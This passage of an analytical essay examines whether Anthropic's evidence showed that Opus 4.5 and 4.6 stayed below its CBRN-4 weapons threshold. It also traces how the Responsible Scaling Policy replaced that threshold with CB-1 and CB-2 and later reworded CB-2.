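- **The relevant abilities:** which skills would make the most difference to them.
- **The link to real harm:** how much an improvement in those skills would increase the danger.

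Governments keep much of what is known about current state weapons programmes secret, for good reasons. A private company can hire biologists and measure how well they write plans, but it can't easily find out whether a particular government lacks good plans, production staff or something else.

A larger trial would estimate uplift on the chosen task more precisely, but it would not show whether that task is one that holds state programmes back. People with access to government information could help more with that question. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic included former government personnel among the graders of its new trial, and CAISI worked with other government partners to test whether the model's ideas would be useful to biology experts in a national security context. Without published results, the public can't tell how far CAISI's work answered the question.

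### Whether the rule-out met the burden of proof

Whether Anthropic showed that Opus 4.5 was sufficiently far from CBRN-4 depends partly on how certain it needed to be.

Writing about the similar threshold for automated AI research, thezvi argued that a company must rule ASL-4 out, "not deem it unlikely". Anthropic's policy was more lenient. It required the company to establish that a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold, barring surprising advances in widely available ways of improving models after training, so a small remaining chance was acceptable.

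By that standard, Anthropic has a reasonable case. Opus 4.5 failed half of the computational tasks, missed both marks in the trial and wrote plans with serious errors. The decision-makers also had an internal report with more detail than the public card. Informed critics accepted the result. Greenblatt thought the model was very likely below the threshold, and thezvi was "holistically satisfied" that it needed only ASL-3 for these weapons.

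Anthropic could also argue that perfect knowledge of state programmes can't be a condition for release, because the company could then never have cleared any model, including ones that could barely answer a biology question. Anyone can see without secret intelligence that a very weak model won't transform a weapons programme. This argument is good for weak models but gets weaker as models improve, because knowing what a programme lacks matters most when a model might be able to supply it.

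The case against Anthropic starts with its policy's requirement that a full assessment include a compelling map of threats. Anthropic specified that the map should cover the actors and the points where a lack of ability would hold an attacker back. In November it admitted that it had a limited understanding of the actors and the relevant abilities, so it is hard to see how its map could be compelling. Strong test results would not fix this, because the policy lists the map and the tests as separate requirements.

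The policy also calls for the stronger safeguards when Anthropic can't rule out a risk to its own satisfaction, and the phrase "less clear than we would like" suggests that it wasn't satisfied. Anthropic had applied ASL-3 in May because of its doubts about Opus 4 and CBRN-3, but in November it responded to its doubts about Opus 4.5 and CBRN-4 by keeping the protections it already had.

The signs of danger were stronger in May, which explains some of this difference. But caution would also have been more disruptive with Opus 4.5, because the ASL-4 protections did not yet exist and applying them would have meant delaying a flagship product. Nothing published shows that the prospect of delay influenced the decision, though it gave Anthropic a strong reason to find the evidence sufficient.

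On balance, the published evidence supports the claim that Opus 4.5 was unlikely to have crossed CBRN-4, but it does not meet the policy's requirement for a compelling account of the threat. Anthropic's own admissions are the best evidence of this shortfall. The company deserves some credit for publishing them, because outsiders would have had much more trouble seeing the problem without them.

The uncertainty also affects whether Anthropic protected the model well enough from theft. Anthropic left targeted state hackers out of ASL-3 security because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not "meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". That is a stricter test than CBRN-4, because help can be meaningful without being substantial. In the trial, Opus 4.5 nearly doubled the scores of PhD biologists. The result may not carry over to real weapons work, but it does little to confirm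 that a stolen copy would give a state no meaningful help.

### A threshold that came before its tests

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) added the CBRN-4 threshold. It took effect on 31 March, less than two months before Anthropic first applied ASL-3. The policy had previously focused on whether a model could help people with basic training. The new threshold also considered how much a model could help experts, and set a point beyond which ASL-3 would no longer be enough.

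In the same update, Anthropic dropped a commitment that would have been useful in November. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it would have needed tests for ASL-4 by the time it had an ASL-3 model. Anthropic said the promise added needless complexity because dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels. It committed instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

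The explanation makes sense for a policy that covers several unrelated dangers, since a model might be very good at AI research and much less useful for making weapons. But dropping the promise also removed a deadline, and Anthropic went on to apply ASL-3 to one model after another while its understanding of the next weapons threshold remained preliminary.

By February 2026, thezvi had lost patience with the preliminary threat model, which he called "flat out unacceptable" and considered basically a violation of Anthropic's policy. The accusation would have been straightforward under the dropped promise, but it now has to rest on the requirement for a compelling map of threats, which leaves more room for judgement.

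### Opus 4.6: the same verdict with fewer tests

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and again concluded that the model had not crossed CBRN-4. It repeated that it could not rule out CBRN-4 as clearly as it would like and that it did not know enough about the threat. Its conclusions omitted the comparison between second-tier and first-tier programmes.

The automated evidence for this argument had largely disappeared by the time of Opus 4.6. That model passed the lower bound on all six computational tasks and scored 0.603 on creative biology, up from 0.524, which Anthropic called a substantial increase. It also beat human experts on a new computational biology test, BioMysteryBench.

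Anthropic relied instead on trials, expert red teaming and quantitative modelling of the risk. As in November, it cited the errors in the PhD biologists' plans as a reason for its decision.

The new trial on novel biology matched the appendix's definition of CBRN-4 more closely. Anthropic designed it to test whether a model could raise people with a strong background in molecular biology to the level of world-class experts. The threshold, which Anthropic set in advance, required both a significant difference between participants with and without a model and full success at the task by at least some participants.

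The second condition made the mark harder to reach, which is appropriate if CBRN-4 means reaching world-class performance. If it means substantial uplift, the doubled scores might have been enough, even though experts did not broadly expect any single plan to succeed. The ambiguity in the threshold therefore carried over into the test's design.

thezvi accepted the decision if Anthropic's results were taken at face value, but he was suspicious of them. He asked why Opus 4.6 had improved on harmless biology and on computational tasks but not in the trials closest to real danger. The trials were small and the deadlines differed, so they could easily have missed an improvement. Another possibility is that the remaining obstacles in weapons work are ones that better general knowledge does little to remove. Thezvi also pointed out that the decision assumed CAISI had found nothing that required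 ASL-4, and he wanted new biology tests before Anthropic released Opus 4.7 or Opus 5.

Anthropic partly agreed about the trend, writing that the margin for ruling out the threshold was narrowing and that it expected later models to be harder to assess.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic never had to make that assessment under the old rules. Later the same month it published its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February and replaced both weapons thresholds with new ones called CB-1 and CB-2 ("CB" stands for "chemical and biological").

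CB-1 concerns weapons that are not novel. It closely resembles CBRN-3, since it is about significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds. But it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and applies only to weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and took the place of CBRN-4. Anthropic has since reworded it:

| | CBRN-4 (March 2025) | CB-2 (February 2026) | CB-2 (as of July 2026) |
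|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the model must do | Substantially uplift the development of CBRN weapons | Significantly help the team to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons | Replace scarce, world-leading specialists, so that the team can go all the way from design to deployment |
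| Scale of harm | Not stated | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| What Anthropic plans to do | Apply ASL-4 protections, which it had not specified | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; recommend ways for governments to detect and respond to the threat | The same |

The February version no longer depended on whether the user was a state, but it required the weapon to be novel and potentially far deadlier than a pandemic that killed millions. A model that helped a government reconstruct a known virus more quickly might have crossed CBRN-4, but would not cross CB-2. This explains why Anthropic later counted the trial with PhD biologists as evidence about known weapons.

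The consequences changed even more. Under the old policy, if Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-4, it would have needed protections that did not exist. Under the new one, it plans to extend the kind of protections it already has to the most likely routes to a novel weapon. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists at least ASL-3 protections at both weapons thresholds among the commitments Anthropic makes regardless of its competitors.

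Anthropic has kept stronger measures as recommendations for the whole industry. For CB-2, it recommends protections strong enough that even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to get past them reliably. It says this would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale developed by RAND, a research organisation, which is much closer to what people had expected of ASL-4. But Anthropic does not promise to adopt these protections alone. It argues that if careful companies paused to build them while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe.

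The change weakened the link between the capability judgement and the release decision. Anthropic has less to lose by admitting that a model has crossed the threshold, so it may find it easier to judge honestly. But in 2026, a finding that a model could substantially help a state programme would not commit Anthropic to building defences against state-level thieves, whereas the same finding in 2025 should have triggered them.

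Anthropic revised CB-2 again in May 2026, in version 3.3, saying it aimed to track the threat of concern more closely. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by ConductAtlas, which monitors changes in companies' terms, Anthropic described the revision as a clarification, not a substantive change.

The wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, suggests that it was more than that. The required scale of harm is lower than in February, so more weapons count. But the model has to do much more, because significant help with part of the work could have been enough in February, while the later wording requires a team to complete the whole process with the model in place of a specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. The threshold could be easier or harder to cross overall, depending on which requirement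 is harder for a particular model to meet.

The revision made the threshold easier to test. In footnotes, Anthropic describes the team, puts the number of world-leading specialists in the hundreds, and sets the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic can now recruit people who resemble that team and see how far they get, instead of having to know exactly what a second-tier state programme lacks.

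This version is also much closer to the appendix of the 2025 policy, with recent PhDs at one end and world-class expertise at the other. Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.5 fits it better than it fits the threshold that applied when the model came out. Plans full of critical failures are strong evidence that a team could not complete the whole process with the model. They were weaker evidence that the model was below the CBRN-4 threshold, because a state programme might have gained a lot from help with only part of the process.

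The new threshold leaves out some of what CBRN-4 was meant to cover. If a model let an experienced state programme finish a weapon in half the time but could not replace its best scientists, it might not reach CB-2, even though Anthropic had named substantial acceleration as a way to cross CBRN-4. The revised wording is also based on the assumption that scarce expertise is the main barrier to novel weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history suggests that organisation can be just as serious. If so, a programme might still fail even if a model replaced its specialists, which would make CB-2 a cautious threshold in that respect.

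Anthropic treats its newest models as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In 2025 it usually said only that it could not rule out the lower threshold. Outside reviewers agreed that Claude Mythos 5.1 probably did not meet the higher one.
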